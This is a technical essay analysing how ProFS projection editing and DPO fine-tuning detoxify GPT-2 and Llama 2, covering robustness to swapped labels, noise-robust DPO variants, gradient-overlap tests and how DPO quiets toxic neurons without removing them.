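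The formula matches the three-pair example on average. One wrong label in three means $p=\tfrac13$, so the toxic entry should fall from 2.33 to 0.78. It falls to 0.33 if the second pair is mislabeled and to 1 if either of the others is, and the average of these three possible results is 0.78. Mislabeling the second pair causes the largest drop because that pair is the most toxic.

As $z$ grows, the gradient from correctly labeled pairs shrinks and the opposing gradient from mislabeled pairs grows. For pairs with the same $\mathbf{d}$, the two cancel when $\sigma(z) = 1-p$, where $p$ is the fraction of wrong labels. This limits $z$ to about 2.2 with 10% wrong labels and 0.85 with 30%, while clean labels impose no limit.

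The first-step factor fits the general trend in GPT-2 but understates the damage. It predicts that 80%, 60%, 40% and 20% of DPO's benefit will remain at the first four levels of noise, but the measured scores correspond to 57%, 33%, 21% and 0%. Toxicity may not fall in proportion to the size of an update, and noisy labels may also cause early stopping to end training sooner.

With half the labels swapped, DPO's expected first update is zero, yet toxicity rose by 3.4 points. The standard deviation across runs was 0.56 points, so the rise is unlikely to be due to chance. Perhaps training towards 250 toxic texts changes the model's output more than training away from another 250, but we can't determine this from the published scores.

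### A contrast without a preferred side

ProFS tolerates wrong labels because it depends on which two texts form a pair, but not on which of them people prefer. Uppaal and colleagues note in passing that swapping all the labels leaves the edit's behavior unchanged. DPO trained on the same swapped pairs would learn to favor toxic text. The two methods therefore do not rely on the same information, and "denoised DPO" is an incomplete description of ProFS, because removing noise from an estimate does not normally erase its sign.

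The same comparison included two other detoxification methods that depend on the sign, as DPO does. DExperts steers each next token towards a non-toxic model and away from a toxic one. Toxification Reversal uses contrasting prompts to find a toxic direction, then steers the attention heads' activations away from it during generation. When Uppaal and colleagues swapped the two models in DExperts, toxicity rose from 13.87% to 88%. Swapping the prompts in Toxification Reversal raised it from 27.94% to 54.86%.

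They count these results as failures of robustness to noise, alongside DPO's result with half the labels swapped. But swapping every label reverses the instruction rather than adding noise, and any method that can follow a preference in either direction *should* respond to it. ProFS passes this test because it doesn't use the direction of the preference.

If every label in HH-Golden had been reversed, ProFS should have produced almost the same edited Mistral 7B, with almost the same win rate, even though the labels would have marked the worse responses as preferred. The improvement in win rate therefore cannot come from knowing which responses were better. It must depend on how the original model wrote, presumably because Mistral already tended to write more like the worse responses and the edit removed that tendency.

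Toxicity probably falls in GPT-2 for a similar reason. On prompts that provoke abuse, the unedited model writes along the toxic direction much more than against it, so deleting the whole component reduces toxicity on balance. But the labels don't show when deletion would raise toxicity instead, as it may have done in the edit to layers 1 to 10, so someone still has to measure the output and know which side of the direction is toxic.

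### Where the tolerance ends

The derivation treats $\boldsymbol{\mu}$, the direction that centering removes, as fixed, but $\boldsymbol{\mu}$ is the mean of the texts *labeled* non-toxic, so wrong labels mix toxic texts into it. The mixing matters little in GPT-2 medium, where Uppaal and colleagues found that the toxic and non-toxic means point in almost the same direction in every layer.

Suppose the non-toxic mean in the example were $(10, 0, 0)$ and a wrong label moved it to $(10, 1, 0)$. The toxic direction has to be perpendicular to the mean, so it would tilt by about six degrees, and the edit would remove a little of the frequent-word direction. Taking the mean over all texts, whatever their labels, would make the edit exactly invariant to wrong labels.

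A more serious limit is that sign invariance protects only against swapped labels. Some pairs have no toxic member and differ mainly in topic or style, so neither order of the labels is right. Suppose we add two such pairs, with centered differences $(0, 0, 5)$ and $(0, 0, -5)$, to the three in the example. The squared context entries then sum to 50.02 and the squared toxicity entries to 17, so the top direction is context. An edit with $k=1$ would delete context and leave almost all of the toxicity.

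An average would handle these two pairs much better, because their context entries cancel and the average toxic entry shrinks only from 2.33 to 1.4. Squaring makes ProFS immune to swapped labels but also prevents unrelated differences from cancelling. In a residual stream with 1,024 entries, differences between varied topics spread over many directions and may never become large in any one of them. The risk is greater when the same irrelevant difference recurs, for instance when one group of texts is consistently more formal.

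The experiment with swapped labels does not test this kind of noise. The harmless texts labeled toxic already add some of it to the data, and ProFS still works with $k=2$. But Uppaal and colleagues warn that such methods are highly sensitive to the choice of directions and that a poor choice can badly damage a model. The larger models, from which they deleted ten directions per layer, seem more at risk.

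### Noise-robust versions of DPO

Plain DPO is not the strongest opponent on this point, because several variants of it try to correct for wrong labels. One of the simplest is robust DPO (rDPO), which assumes that a known share $\varepsilon$ of the labels is wrong. As *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) explains, it subtracts the expected contribution of the wrong labels from the loss:

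$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{rDPO}} = \frac{(1-\varepsilon)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{as labeled}} - \varepsilon\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{swapped}}}{1-2\varepsilon}$$

At the first step, this amounts to dividing the update by $1-2\varepsilon$, which exactly offsets the factor $(1-2p)$ if $\varepsilon=p$. The update becomes 2.5 times larger when 30% of the labels are wrong, and the formula divides by zero when half are wrong. The correction scales the random error by the same factor as the update, so it restores the average size of the step without making any single step more reliable.

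Conservative DPO (cDPO) instead adds the loss for the swapped labels, with weight $\varepsilon$, to keep the model from becoming too confident in any label. At the first step, this multiplies the update by a further factor of $1-2\varepsilon$. In *Towards Robust Alignment of Language Models* (2024), a cDPO model ranked 63.48% of pairs correctly without added noise but only 55.31% with 40% noise, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

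Newer methods are designed to assess each pair's label separately. *PLC-DPO* (Cho, Ahn and Yun, 2026) starts with ordinary DPO, then uses the model's own ranking of a pair as evidence about its label. If the ranking strongly contradicts the label, training shifts towards the reversed label, and if the model barely distinguishes the two texts, training treats them as a tie. *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (RW-DPO; Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu, 2026) gives every pair a reliability weight. The weight stays at 1 unless the model's ranking clearly contradicts the label, and a weight of 0 reverses the label completely.

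Luo and colleagues compared these methods on Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small chat model, with 19,852 pairs of assistant responses. A separate reward model judged each tuned model's answers to 2,000 prompts against those of a model trained by DPO on clean labels, so a score of 50 means the two models did equally well. They gave rDPO and cDPO the true share of wrong labels.

| Win rate (%) against clean-label DPO | 0% swapped | 10% | 20% | 30% |
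|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 50.0 | 45.9 | 41.7 | 34.5 |
| cDPO | – | 43.9 | 36.6 | 29.9 |
| rDPO | – | 49.4 | 46.6 | 40.0 |
| PLC-DPO | 53.8 | 53.7 | 54.2 | 54.0 |
| RW-DPO | 52.8 | 53.4 | 53.7 | 55.1 |

With up to 30% of labels wrong, the two newest variants are as insensitive to swaps as ProFS, at least on this data. So training on preferences can avoid the collapse seen in plain DPO.

Much of these variants' benefit may come from a general softening of the training signal rather than from finding the mislabeled pairs. RW-DPO flagged only 30–31% of the swapped pairs, along with 11–13% of the correct ones. PLC-DPO spread its corrections evenly, so swapped pairs received no more of them than they would by chance. Both methods also beat DPO when no labels were swapped.

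Cho and colleagues report better detection in their own tests. With 20% of labels corrupted, a swapped pair had a 73% chance of being rated more likely to be mislabeled than an unswapped one. After training with 30% of labels swapped, PLC-DPO also won 61.88% of comparisons with DPO trained on clean labels. However, this figure comes from a single run on a small test set, and the win rate rose and fell by several points as noise increased. They add that the method can go wrong when the model and its reference share systematic errors.

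Results on safety data, which is closer to toxicity data, are less encouraging. *CompassDPO* (2026) reports tests on a set of pairs about harmful requests, with up to 30% of the labels swapped. Every method got worse as noise increased, including the paper's own, and plain DPO was highly sensitive to it. We don't yet know how any of these variants would do on the toxicity pairs that Uppaal and colleagues used to test ProFS.

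All of these DPO variants still need most labels to be right. Luo and colleagues point out that their objective has the same value if every label is reversed and every weight $w$ becomes $1-w$. RW-DPO therefore begins with an ordinary DPO fit, which selects the solution in which most labels are right. When half the labels are wrong at random, that first fit cannot select between the two solutions, and no variant of DPO can recover from the labels which side people prefer.

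## Is the projection a denoised DPO step? The derivation and its two tests

ProFS does not use information about which text in a pair people prefer, but it might still move the weights in the direction DPO first moves them. Uppaal and colleagues argue that it does, using a derivation in a much simpler model and two measurements on GPT-2 medium.

Uppaal, He and colleagues state the link slightly less confidently in the conference version of their paper than in the first version, *DeTox* (2024). In the *DeTox* abstract, they say that they "establish both theoretical and empirical connections" between the two methods. In the conference abstract, they say that they "attempt to connect" tuning with editing "by establishing" the same connections. In both versions, they describe the connection as conceptual where they derive it.

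Uppaal and colleagues claim more in their later accounts. On the project page, they write that the methods change the same thing in different ways. In an article from November 2025, they call editing and optimization "two implementations of the same underlying mechanism". A conceptual connection in a toy model is not enough to support that claim.

### The gradient of a one-layer model

The derivation replaces the transformer with a single weight matrix $W$. A vector $\mathbf{x}$ encodes the text so far, $W$ turns it into another vector of the same length, and the model compares the result with the stored vector $\mathbf{e}_y$ of every token $y$:

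$$\pi_W(y\mid \mathbf{x}) = \frac{\exp(\mathbf{e}_y^\top W\mathbf{x})}{Z(\mathbf{x})}$$

$Z(\mathbf{x})$ is the normalizing factor that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Uppaal and colleagues chose this model because GPT-2 also ends by comparing a vector with the token vectors. They acknowledge that a real transformer processes its input nonlinearly before that comparison.

If we ignore $Z$ for now, the gradient of $\log \pi_W(y\mid\mathbf{x})$ with respect to $W$ is $\mathbf{e}_y\mathbf{x}^\top$, a matrix whose $(r, c)$ entry is the $r$-th entry of $\mathbf{e}_y$ times the $c$-th entry of $\mathbf{x}$. The token is on the output side of this matrix and the context is on the input side. Adding a small multiple of the matrix to $W$ makes inputs resembling $\mathbf{x}$ push the output towards $\mathbf{e}_y$, which makes token $y$ more probable.

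To keep the formulas short, the derivation also reduces each text to one predicted token. At the first step every pair has a weight of one half, so the DPO gradient over $N$ pairs is

$$G = \frac{\beta}{2N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(\mathbf{e}_i^{\text{tox}}(\mathbf{x}_i^{\text{tox}})^\top - \mathbf{e}_i^{\text{non}}(\mathbf{x}_i^{\text{non}})^\top\right)$$

Here $\mathbf{e}_i^{\text{tox}}$ is the vector of the token that follows context $\mathbf{x}_i^{\text{tox}}$ in the toxic text, and the non-toxic vectors are defined the same way. Training moves against the gradient, so it subtracts the toxic products and adds the non-toxic ones.

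The published formula lacks the factor of one half and has the opposite sign. The appendix labels the toxic text $y^+$ but uses a loss that raises the probability of $y^+$, so read literally it describes training towards toxicity. Neither error affects the direction of the argument once the labels are swapped.

The next move is to substitute the factor model, which splits each context vector into frequent words, toxicity, context and noise. Each pair then contributes

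$$\underbrace{(a^{\text{tox}}\mathbf{e}^{\text{tox}} - a^{\text{non}}\mathbf{e}^{\text{non}})\boldsymbol{\mu}^\top}_{\text{frequent words}} + \underbrace{\mathbf{e}^{\text{tox}}(B\mathbf{f})^\top}_{\text{toxicity}} + \underbrace{(\mathbf{e}^{\text{tox}}-\mathbf{e}^{\text{non}})(\tilde{B}\tilde{\mathbf{f}})^\top}_{\text{context}} + \underbrace{\mathbf{e}^{\text{tox}}(\mathbf{u}^{\text{tox}})^\top - \mathbf{e}^{\text{non}}(\mathbf{u}^{\text{non}})^\top}_{\text{noise}}$$

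with the index $i$ left out. Uppaal and colleagues read this as a toxic signal in $B$ with other material mixed in, which makes a DPO step a noisy removal of toxic information from $W$. They then reason that a better estimate of $B$ would allow a cleaner removal. ProFS gets such an estimate from the SVD, hence "denoised".

Averaging over many pairs shrinks the noise term but not the frequent-word term, whose average is generally not zero. The context term also remains. ProFS cancels the shared context by subtracting the paired vectors, but the DPO gradient multiplies each context vector by a token vector, and the two tokens usually differ. Uppaal and colleagues mention $B$, $\boldsymbol{\mu}$ and noise in their summary of the result but omit the context.

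The project page avoids this problem by using the same token for both texts. The gradient for a pair then becomes $\mathbf{e}_y(\mathbf{x}^{\text{tox}}-\mathbf{x}^{\text{non}})^\top$, the context cancels, and the gradient closely resembles the difference matrix in ProFS. But when both texts continue with the same word, the pair no longer contrasts an obscenity with a harmless word, and that contrast is a large part of what DPO trains on.

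### What happens to the normalizing factors

Checking the algebra turns up two further gaps, neither of which Uppaal and colleagues discuss. One concerns $Z$. The exact gradient of the log probability is

$$\nabla_W \log\pi_W(y\mid\mathbf{x}) = \left(\mathbf{e}_y - \bar{\mathbf{e}}(\mathbf{x})\right)\mathbf{x}^\top$$

where $\bar{\mathbf{e}}(\mathbf{x})$ is the average of all token vectors, weighted by the probability that the model gives each token after $\mathbf{x}$. The paper drops $\bar{\mathbf{e}}$ because the normalizing factors supposedly cancel when one subtracts the non-toxic text from the toxic one.

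They do cancel if both tokens follow the same context, as is the case for one-token continuations of a shared prompt. But then $\mathbf{x}^{\text{tox}}$ and $\mathbf{x}^{\text{non}}$ are the same vector, and the pair contributes $(\mathbf{e}^{\text{tox}}-\mathbf{e}^{\text{non}})\mathbf{x}^\top$. The pair differs only in the predicted tokens, so no toxic factor can separate the inputs.

With longer continuations, the contexts diverge as soon as the texts do. Toxic content can then enter the input, as the derivation requires, but the normalizing factors no longer cancel. So the derivation cannot have both different inputs and normalizing factors that cancel.

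This gap is fairly easy to fix by putting $\bar{\mathbf{e}}$ back. The toxic term becomes $(\mathbf{e}^{\text{tox}}-\bar{\mathbf{e}}(\mathbf{x}^{\text{tox}}))(B\mathbf{f})^\top$, which still contains $B$. Each token now contributes the difference between its embedding and the model's expected embedding, so a slur that the model was almost certain to write contributes almost nothing to the first step.

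### Input side and output side

The other, more important gap is that the appendix switches without comment from the input side of the matrix to the output side. In the toxic term, $\mathbf{e}^{\text{tox}}(B\mathbf{f})^\top$, the toxic directions are on the input side. Removing them there would stop $W$ from responding to toxic content in the context, which amounts to replacing $W$ with $W(I-P)$. ProFS instead replaces $W$ with $(I-P)W$, so the layer still responds to toxic contexts but can't *write* along a toxic direction.

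A two-entry example shows the difference. Let the entries stand for toxicity and topic, so that $P$ keeps only the first, and let

$$W = \begin{pmatrix}0.9 & 0.5\\ 0.2 & 0.7\end{pmatrix}$$

For a harmless context $(0,1)$, the original output is $(0.5, 0.7)$, which is partly toxic. The input-side edit leaves this output unchanged because the input has no toxic entry to remove, while the output-side edit gives $(0, 0.7)$. For a toxic context $(1,0)$, the original output is $(0.9, 0.2)$, the input-side edit gives $(0,0)$, and the output-side edit gives $(0, 0.2)$. So the input-side edit would do nothing when a harmless opening, such as "full of" in the challenge prompts, leads to a rude word.

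The two edits coincide exactly when $PW = WP$, meaning that $W$ maps toxic directions only to toxic directions and all other directions only to non-toxic ones. In the example, both off-diagonal numbers would have to be zero. The residual stream makes this condition somewhat more plausible. A toxic component that an early layer adds persists unless a later layer changes it, so a direction tends to have a similar meaning at a layer's input and output. But a toxic neuron that fires on a non-toxic context breaks the condition.

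The input-side version does not exist for the matrices that ProFS actually edits. GPT-2 medium's value matrix takes 4,096 activations as input, while stream vectors have 1,024 entries, so a projection built from stream vectors can only multiply that matrix from the output side.

### The same argument for value vectors

One can rescue much of the idea by working out the gradient for the value vectors themselves. The top layer is the simplest case, because what its MLP writes goes through only a final normalization before the model compares it with the token vectors. If we ignore that normalization, the first DPO step changes the value vector of neuron $i$ in proportion to

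$$\sum_{\text{non-toxic}} m_i\left(\mathbf{e}_y-\bar{\mathbf{e}}\right) \;-\; \sum_{\text{toxic}} m_i\left(\mathbf{e}_y-\bar{\mathbf{e}}\right)$$

The sums run over the token positions in the two sets of texts, and $m_i$ is the neuron's activation at each position. A neuron that fires in the toxic texts therefore moves away from the tokens that follow, and it moves further the more strongly it fired.

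This puts the toxic tokens on the output side, where ProFS makes its edit, so the link now depends on whether the vectors of the tokens in toxic texts point along the toxic subspace, and no longer on $W$ commuting with $P$. The vectors of obscenities do to some extent, since obscenities are the top tokens of the first toxic direction. But most words in a toxic text are ordinary, and their vectors add their own directions to the step. These additions cancel only if the non-toxic texts contain similar words in places where the same neurons fire.

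Later layers transform a lower-layer neuron's contribution before it reaches the output. The gradient in lower layers therefore no longer consists of plain token vectors, so the link between the DPO step and the toxic subspace is probably weaker there.

### What a projection does that a gradient step does not

Even if the first DPO step lay entirely inside the toxic subspace, it would not have to resemble the ProFS edit. With learning rate $\eta$, gradient descent changes the weights by $-\eta G$, while ProFS changes them by $-PW$. The training texts determine $G$ neuron by neuron, but in ProFS they only select the subspace, and the weights determine how much to remove.

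| | One DPO gradient step | ProFS projection |
|---|---|---|
| Change to the value matrix | $-\eta G$ | $-PW$ |
| What sets the size | Learning rate, $\beta$ and the training texts | The weights' existing component in the subspace |
| Neuron nearly silent on the training texts | Almost no change | Loses its toxic component |
| Value vector that already points against toxicity | Can move further against it | Loses that component too |
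| Doing it again | Moves the weights again | Changes nothing |

If one value vector has a toxic component of 0.9, another has −0.9, and each DPO step subtracts 0.01 from both, the components reach 0 and −1.8 after 90 steps. After 180 steps the first is at −0.9, and its vector pushes against toxicity whenever its neuron has a positive activation. Real steps change in size and direction during training, but nothing in the loss makes the components stop at zero. The projection sets both components to zero at once, and repeating it has no further effect because $(I-P)^2 = I-P$.

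There *is* a loss for which the ProFS edit is exactly one gradient step:

$$\mathcal{L}(W) = \tfrac{1}{2}\|PW\|_F^2$$

The Frobenius norm $\|\cdot\|_F$ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. With $P$ fixed, the gradient of this loss is $PW$, so a gradient descent step of size 1 gives $W-PW$. ProFS can therefore be described as gradient descent on a penalty for any component in the subspace, whatever its sign, which is a different objective from DPO's.

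A more literal "denoised DPO step" would filter the DPO gradient, changing the weights by $-\eta PG$. It would preserve the preferred side of each pair and the amount by which each neuron should change, but discard everything outside the toxic subspace. Uppaal and colleagues do not test this version, which would lie between the two methods they compare. It would lose the projection's resistance to swapped labels, since $G$ depends on the labels.

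### How much of the first gradient lies in the toxic subspace

The first of their two tests asks whether DPO gradients move the weights in a direction similar to the projection's. Uppaal and colleagues computed the gradient of the DPO loss at the first training step for the value matrix of every layer, using 8, 32 or 128 samples. For each layer they then calculated

$$\frac{\|PG\|_F}{\|G\|_F}$$

This ratio is 1 if the whole gradient lies in the subspace that ProFS removes, and 0 if none of it does. The baseline replaces $G$ with a matrix of independent random numbers and averages the ratio over ten draws. This test bears on the edit more directly than the derivation does, because it uses the real network instead of the one-layer model and examines the output side of the gradient.

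The ratios were well above the random baseline, and they rose in upper layers and with more samples. Uppaal and colleagues take the rise across layers as another reason to edit only the upper layers, and the rise with sample size as a sign that DPO needs many pairs to average out noise. The rise across layers also fits the calculation for value vectors above, in which the top layer has the most direct link to the token vectors.

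Their phrase "substantially correlated" is fair relative to chance. A random matrix should give a ratio of about $\sqrt{2/1024}\approx 0.044$ for a two-dimensional subspace of a 1,024-dimensional stream. The highest mark on their plot's scale is 0.45, so the plotted ratios could be roughly ten times as large.

But it leaves no room for ratios of one half or more, and even 0.45 is less than it seems. Lengths at right angles do not add up, while their squares do, so the share of the gradient inside the subspace is the square of the ratio:

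| Ratio | Inside the toxic subspace | Outside |
|---|---|---|
| 0.044 (random matrix) | 0.2% | 99.8% |
| 0.20 | 4% | 96% |
| 0.45 | 20% | 80% |
| 0.50 | 25% | 75% |

At the top of the range, about four fifths of the first DPO gradient lies outside the subspace that ProFS deletes. The share outside is larger in lower layers and with fewer samples.

What lies inside need not match the ProFS edit either. The ratio is the same for $G$ and $-G$, so it would be just as high for a step that made the model more toxic. It also takes no account of how the gradient divides its change among the 4,096 neurons. A measure that does is the cosine between the two weight changes, which is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. Writing $\langle A, B\rangle$ for the sum of the products of matching entries,

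$$\frac{\langle G, PW\rangle}{\|G\|_F\,\|PW\|_F} = \frac{\langle PG, PW\rangle}{\|G\|_F\,\|PW\|_F} \le \frac{\|PG\|_F}{\|G\|_F}$$

So the published ratio is an upper limit on this cosine. If the ratio stays below one half, the first DPO step and the ProFS edit are at least 60 degrees apart in every layer. An angle of 60 degrees would still be a real resemblance, because two unrelated changes to a matrix with over four million weights would be almost exactly at right angles. However, the true angle could be much closer to 90 degrees, or even larger. Uppaal and colleagues do not report the cosine, which could be computed from the two matrices in a line of code.

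The random baseline is also easy to beat. A real gradient is a sum of products of activations and signals backpropagated from the output, and it tends to concentrate in a modest number of directions. The toxic subspace comes from the same network's response to the same kind of text, so the two might overlap somewhat even without a special link between DPO and toxicity. A stronger baseline would be the gradient of a DPO loss for an unrelated preference, such as formal over casual text, or the gradient of ordinary next-word training on the same sentences. The steering that Lee and colleagues used to produce the toxic texts may raise the ratio further.

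Is the part outside the subspace just noise? Suppose it is, and that the ratio with 128 samples is 0.45. The squared size of sampling noise falls in proportion to the number of samples. If we ignore the little noise that lands inside the subspace, the ratio should then be about:

| Samples | Predicted ratio if everything outside is noise |
|---|---|
| 8 | 0.13 |
| 32 | 0.24 |
| 128 | 0.45 |
| 512 | 0.71 |
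| 24,576 | 0.99 |

If the ratio instead levels off well below 1, DPO's first step consistently points partly in other directions. This seems more likely, because DPO has no rank limit to filter out differences in style and topic.

According to the project page, the two methods move the weights in almost the same direction when given enough data. The test stops at 128 samples, far too few to check that claim. Extending the test to all 24,576 pairs would require computing more gradients but no training.

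### How each layer changes the next word

The other test compares the methods by their effects on the output. Uppaal and colleagues took GPT-2 medium and replaced layers 11 to $L$ with the corresponding layers of a fully trained DPO model. They increased $L$ from 11 to 24 and recorded how the probabilities of individual tokens changed. They then repeated this with the ProFS edit applied to layers 11 to $L$. They compared the methods on the tokens whose probabilities rose or fell most.

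ProFS and DPO both made obscenities and insults less likely and frequent tokens, including "a", "will" and a quotation mark, more likely. The average changes were small, at most about one percentage point per token. Each additional layer added to the effect, but later layers contributed more with ProFS than with DPO.

They also changed one layer at a time and added up the separate effects. If $r_{11:L}(t)$ is the change for token $t$ when layers 11 to $L$ change together, and $r_j(t)$ is the change when only layer $j$ does, then for both methods

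$$r_{11:L}(t) \approx \sum_{j=11}^{L} r_j(t)$$

On the project page the two patterns have become "nearly identical", and a sign that the methods influence similar internal mechanisms.

Much of this agreement would appear with almost any detoxification method that works. If a method makes obscenities less likely, they will be among the tokens whose probability falls most. Since probabilities must sum to 1, other tokens must gain, and frequent tokens have the most room for a visible gain. The additivity is also unsurprising, because every layer adds its output to the same residual stream, and small changes to a smooth function have nearly additive effects whatever caused them.

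The gradual build-up across layers is more informative. It is evidence against the possibility that DPO acts only in one or two upper layers while ProFS acts in many. A method applied only to the last layer, such as Lee and colleagues' subtraction, would produce a very different curve, with no effect until the end.

Even so, the comparison changes different things in the two models, since a layer from the DPO model has its own attention weights, keys and values, while ProFS edits only the values. The curves might look the same even if the DPO layers lower an obscenity's probability by making a toxic neuron fire less and the ProFS layers lower it by changing what that neuron writes. The test also starts at layer 11, so it leaves out anything DPO does in the ten layers below.

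To separate these possibilities, one could vary the experiment slightly by moving only the DPO model's value matrices into the original GPT-2, then only the keys, then only the attention weights, and measuring toxicity each time. If DPO and ProFS worked through the same weights, moving the value matrices alone should produce most of the reduction.

### From one step to a trained model

The gradient test measures the direction of a single DPO step at the start of training. It does not measure the step's effect on toxicity, which would be negligible at a learning rate of $10^{-6}$. The layer test uses a fully trained DPO model but measures only its outputs. The derivation covers only one step, so it does not connect the two tests.

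In the one-layer model, the gradient's possible directions stay fairly simple throughout training because the contexts $\mathbf{x}$ are fixed and only the weight of each pair and the model's expectations $\bar{\mathbf{e}}$ change. In a transformer, changes to one layer alter the inputs to all the layers above it, so later steps use different activations and different signals from the output. The steps also change keys and attention weights, for which the paper gives no derivation and does not measure overlap. Many optimizers also rescale each weight's gradient based on that gradient's recent size, which can turn even the first step away from $-G$.

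How much this matters depends on how far training moves the model from its starting point. With a very low learning rate, the model may stay close to that point for the first few hundred steps. Each step in the default setup uses only four pairs, but the sum of these steps would then resemble the gradient over many pairs, which is the favorable case for the denoising argument. That approximation is less reliable over thousands of steps, and Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2025) found that activation shifts were spread across all MLP neurons by the end of training.

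The overlap ratio and the cosine would be just as easy to compute for the total weight change (the trained value matrix minus the original one). They would test the claim about what the methods change far more directly than the same measures computed on the first gradient.

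## DPO in GPT-2: the toxic neurons stay and the activations move around them

Lee and colleagues first claimed that DPO leaves a model's toxic weights in place in January 2024, in a study that covered only GPT-2 medium. The version they presented at the International Conference on Machine Learning that July added Llama 2 7B. In both versions, they conclude that DPO "bypasses" the ability to write toxic text rather than removing it.

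### Finding the toxic neurons

The search began with the probe that had also steered the generation of the toxic training texts. Lee and colleagues trained it on the residual stream, averaged over each comment's tokens, and it correctly classified 94% of held-out comments from the Jigsaw dataset. They do not report what share of the comments were toxic, so this figure is hard to judge. If one in ten were toxic, a probe that labeled every comment harmless would be 90% accurate.

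They then compared the probe's direction with every value vector in the model and kept the 128 with the highest cosine similarity, about 0.13% of GPT-2 medium's 98,304 neurons. These neurons promote different kinds of abuse. The top tokens for neuron 255 in layer 16 include "disgrace", "shameful" and "coward", and the top tokens for neuron 2669 in layer 18 include "idiots", "whining" and "smug". In an SVD of the 128 vectors, the first direction promotes insults and obscenities, and the next two promote sexual words.

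To check that these vectors really promote toxicity, Lee and colleagues ran the subtraction experiment with them as well as with the probe's direction, again matching the DPO model's perplexity:

| Change to GPT-2 medium | Toxicity | Perplexity | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.453 | 21.7 | 0.193 |
| Subtract the probe's direction | 0.245 | 23.56 | 0.193 |
| Subtract the first SVD direction | 0.268 | 23.48 | 0.193 |
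| Subtract the value vector of neuron 770, layer 19 | 0.305 | 23.30 | 0.192 |
| DPO | 0.208 | 23.34 | 0.195 |

None of the changes had much effect on F1, which measures how many tokens the model's continuation of a Wikipedia sentence shares with the real one. The outputs of the DPO model and the model without neuron 770's vector also look alike. After "Holy", both wrote "cow", while GPT-2 wrote an obscenity.

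The subtraction shows that these directions matter for toxic output. It is weaker evidence about the neurons, because it removes the same amount at every token, whether or not the corresponding neuron fired. The table also lacks a control, such as subtracting an unrelated vector scaled so that it raises perplexity by the same amount.

### What DPO changed and what it left alone

Lee and colleagues first looked at where in the network the difference appears. They took 295 prompts that GPT-2 continued with one particular obscenity and compared the residual stream with the vocabulary after every layer, not just the last, to track the word's probability. In the original model, the layers that raised this probability most were all MLP layers. After DPO, the probability rose far less.

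DPO left the toxic neurons in those layers almost unchanged. Every parameter in the model, including these neurons' keys and values, the token embeddings and the attention weights, had a cosine similarity above 0.99 with its old value. But when both models generated 20 tokens after each of the 1,199 challenge prompts, the mean activation of the most toxic neurons was lower in the DPO model.

A cosine above 0.99 still allows a vector to turn by up to eight degrees, which takes a sideways movement of about 14% of its length. By this measure, a projection would also leave most neurons "unchanged". If a tenth of a value vector's length lies along the toxic direction, removing that component gives a cosine of 0.995. The two methods differ clearly only in strongly toxic neurons. A vector with half its length along the toxic direction would have a cosine of 0.87 after a projection, whereas DPO keeps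 it above 0.99. The comparison with ProFS therefore depends on the few toxic value vectors, not on the finding that every parameter barely moved.

### How a shift in the stream quiets a neuron

If the layers below a neuron change the residual stream by an offset $\boldsymbol{\delta}$, the stream's dot product with the neuron's key becomes

$$(\mathbf{x}+\boldsymbol{\delta})\cdot\mathbf{k} = \mathbf{x}\cdot\mathbf{k} + \boldsymbol{\delta}\cdot\mathbf{k}$$

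Suppose the first term is 2 and the second is −2.5. Their sum is −0.5, so the activation after GELU is about −0.15, whereas it would be 1.95 without the second term. The neuron is now nearly inactive, although its key and value are the same as before.

Lee and colleagues looked for such an offset by running both models on the same prompts and subtracting one stream from the other just before the MLP in layer 19, which contains neuron 770. The stream moved in roughly the same direction for every prompt they plotted, and neuron 770 fired less after the move. They found similar shifts in layers 12, 13 and 18, which contain other highly toxic neurons. The shared direction across prompts is more informative than the separation between the two models in the plots, because one axis is the average shift itself, which guarantees some separation.

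To trace the offset to the weights that produce it, Lee and colleagues next compared its direction with the change in each value vector in the lower layers. Most of the value vectors had moved in nearly the opposite direction to the offset, especially in the layers just below 19, although one would expect them to have moved along it.

This happens because most neurons are inactive on any given input, and inactive neurons have slightly negative activations. If training changes a neuron's value vector by $\Delta\mathbf{v}$, its output changes by $m\,\Delta\mathbf{v}$, where $m$ is the neuron's activation. When $m$ is negative, shifting the value vector in the direction opposite to the offset pushes the residual stream in the offset's direction.

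DPO can shift the residual stream substantially while hardly changing any single weight, because the small contributions of many neurons add up. Suppose every value vector below layer 19 moves by 0.001 against the offset and every activation is −0.1. Each neuron then adds 0.0001 along the offset, and the 77,824 neurons in those 19 layers (numbered from 0) together add about 7.8.

Lee and colleagues explain why the backward movement helps, but not why training produces it. The gradient accounts for that too. Let $\mathbf{g}$ be the direction in which the stream should move at some position to lower the loss. A plain gradient step with learning rate $\eta$ changes the value vector, and with it the neuron's contribution at that position, by

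$$\Delta\mathbf{v} = \eta\, m\,\mathbf{g}, \qquad m\,\Delta\mathbf{v} = \eta\, m^2\,\mathbf{g}$$

Since $m^2$ is never negative, the contribution always changes in the useful direction. Active neurons do this by moving their value vectors along $\mathbf{g}$, and inactive ones by moving theirs against it. The same pattern should therefore appear whenever someone fine-tunes a GELU network, with or without DPO and whatever the training data.

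The cosines also don't measure how much of the offset comes from the value vectors. Attention weights and token embeddings changed too, and both write to the same residual stream. Lee and colleagues report the directions of the value-vector changes but not their combined size.

If the offset points away from the toxic direction, the backward movement has shifted most value vectors in the lower layers slightly towards toxicity, whereas a projection would remove their toxic components. The offset may not point that way, because it only has to point away from the toxic neurons' keys, and a neuron's key and value can point in unrelated directions. The angle between the offset and the probe's direction would settle this, but Lee and colleagues do not report it.

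### A second model without the same pattern

In Llama 2, each neuron's activation is the product of two numbers computed from the residual stream, one of which acts as a gate that can shut the neuron off. DPO reduced the model's toxicity from 0.359 to 0.138 and again kept every parameter's cosine similarity above 0.99. For the most toxic neurons, both the gate and the other factor shrank. Lee and colleagues did not find the backward movement of value vectors in lower layers that they had seen in GPT-2.

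The toxic value vectors survive in both models, but the evidence supports the offset mechanism only in GPT-2. In Llama 2, the factors may have shrunk because the incoming stream changed, because many slight changes in the neurons' own input weights added up, or both. The published measurements do not separate these possibilities. Measured by F1, DPO also did more damage to Llama 2 than to GPT-2, with Llama 2's score falling from 0.227 to 0.194.

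### What the reversal shows

The small change to seven toxic neurons that brought the DPO model's toxicity back to 0.458 left its perplexity practically unchanged, at 23.30.

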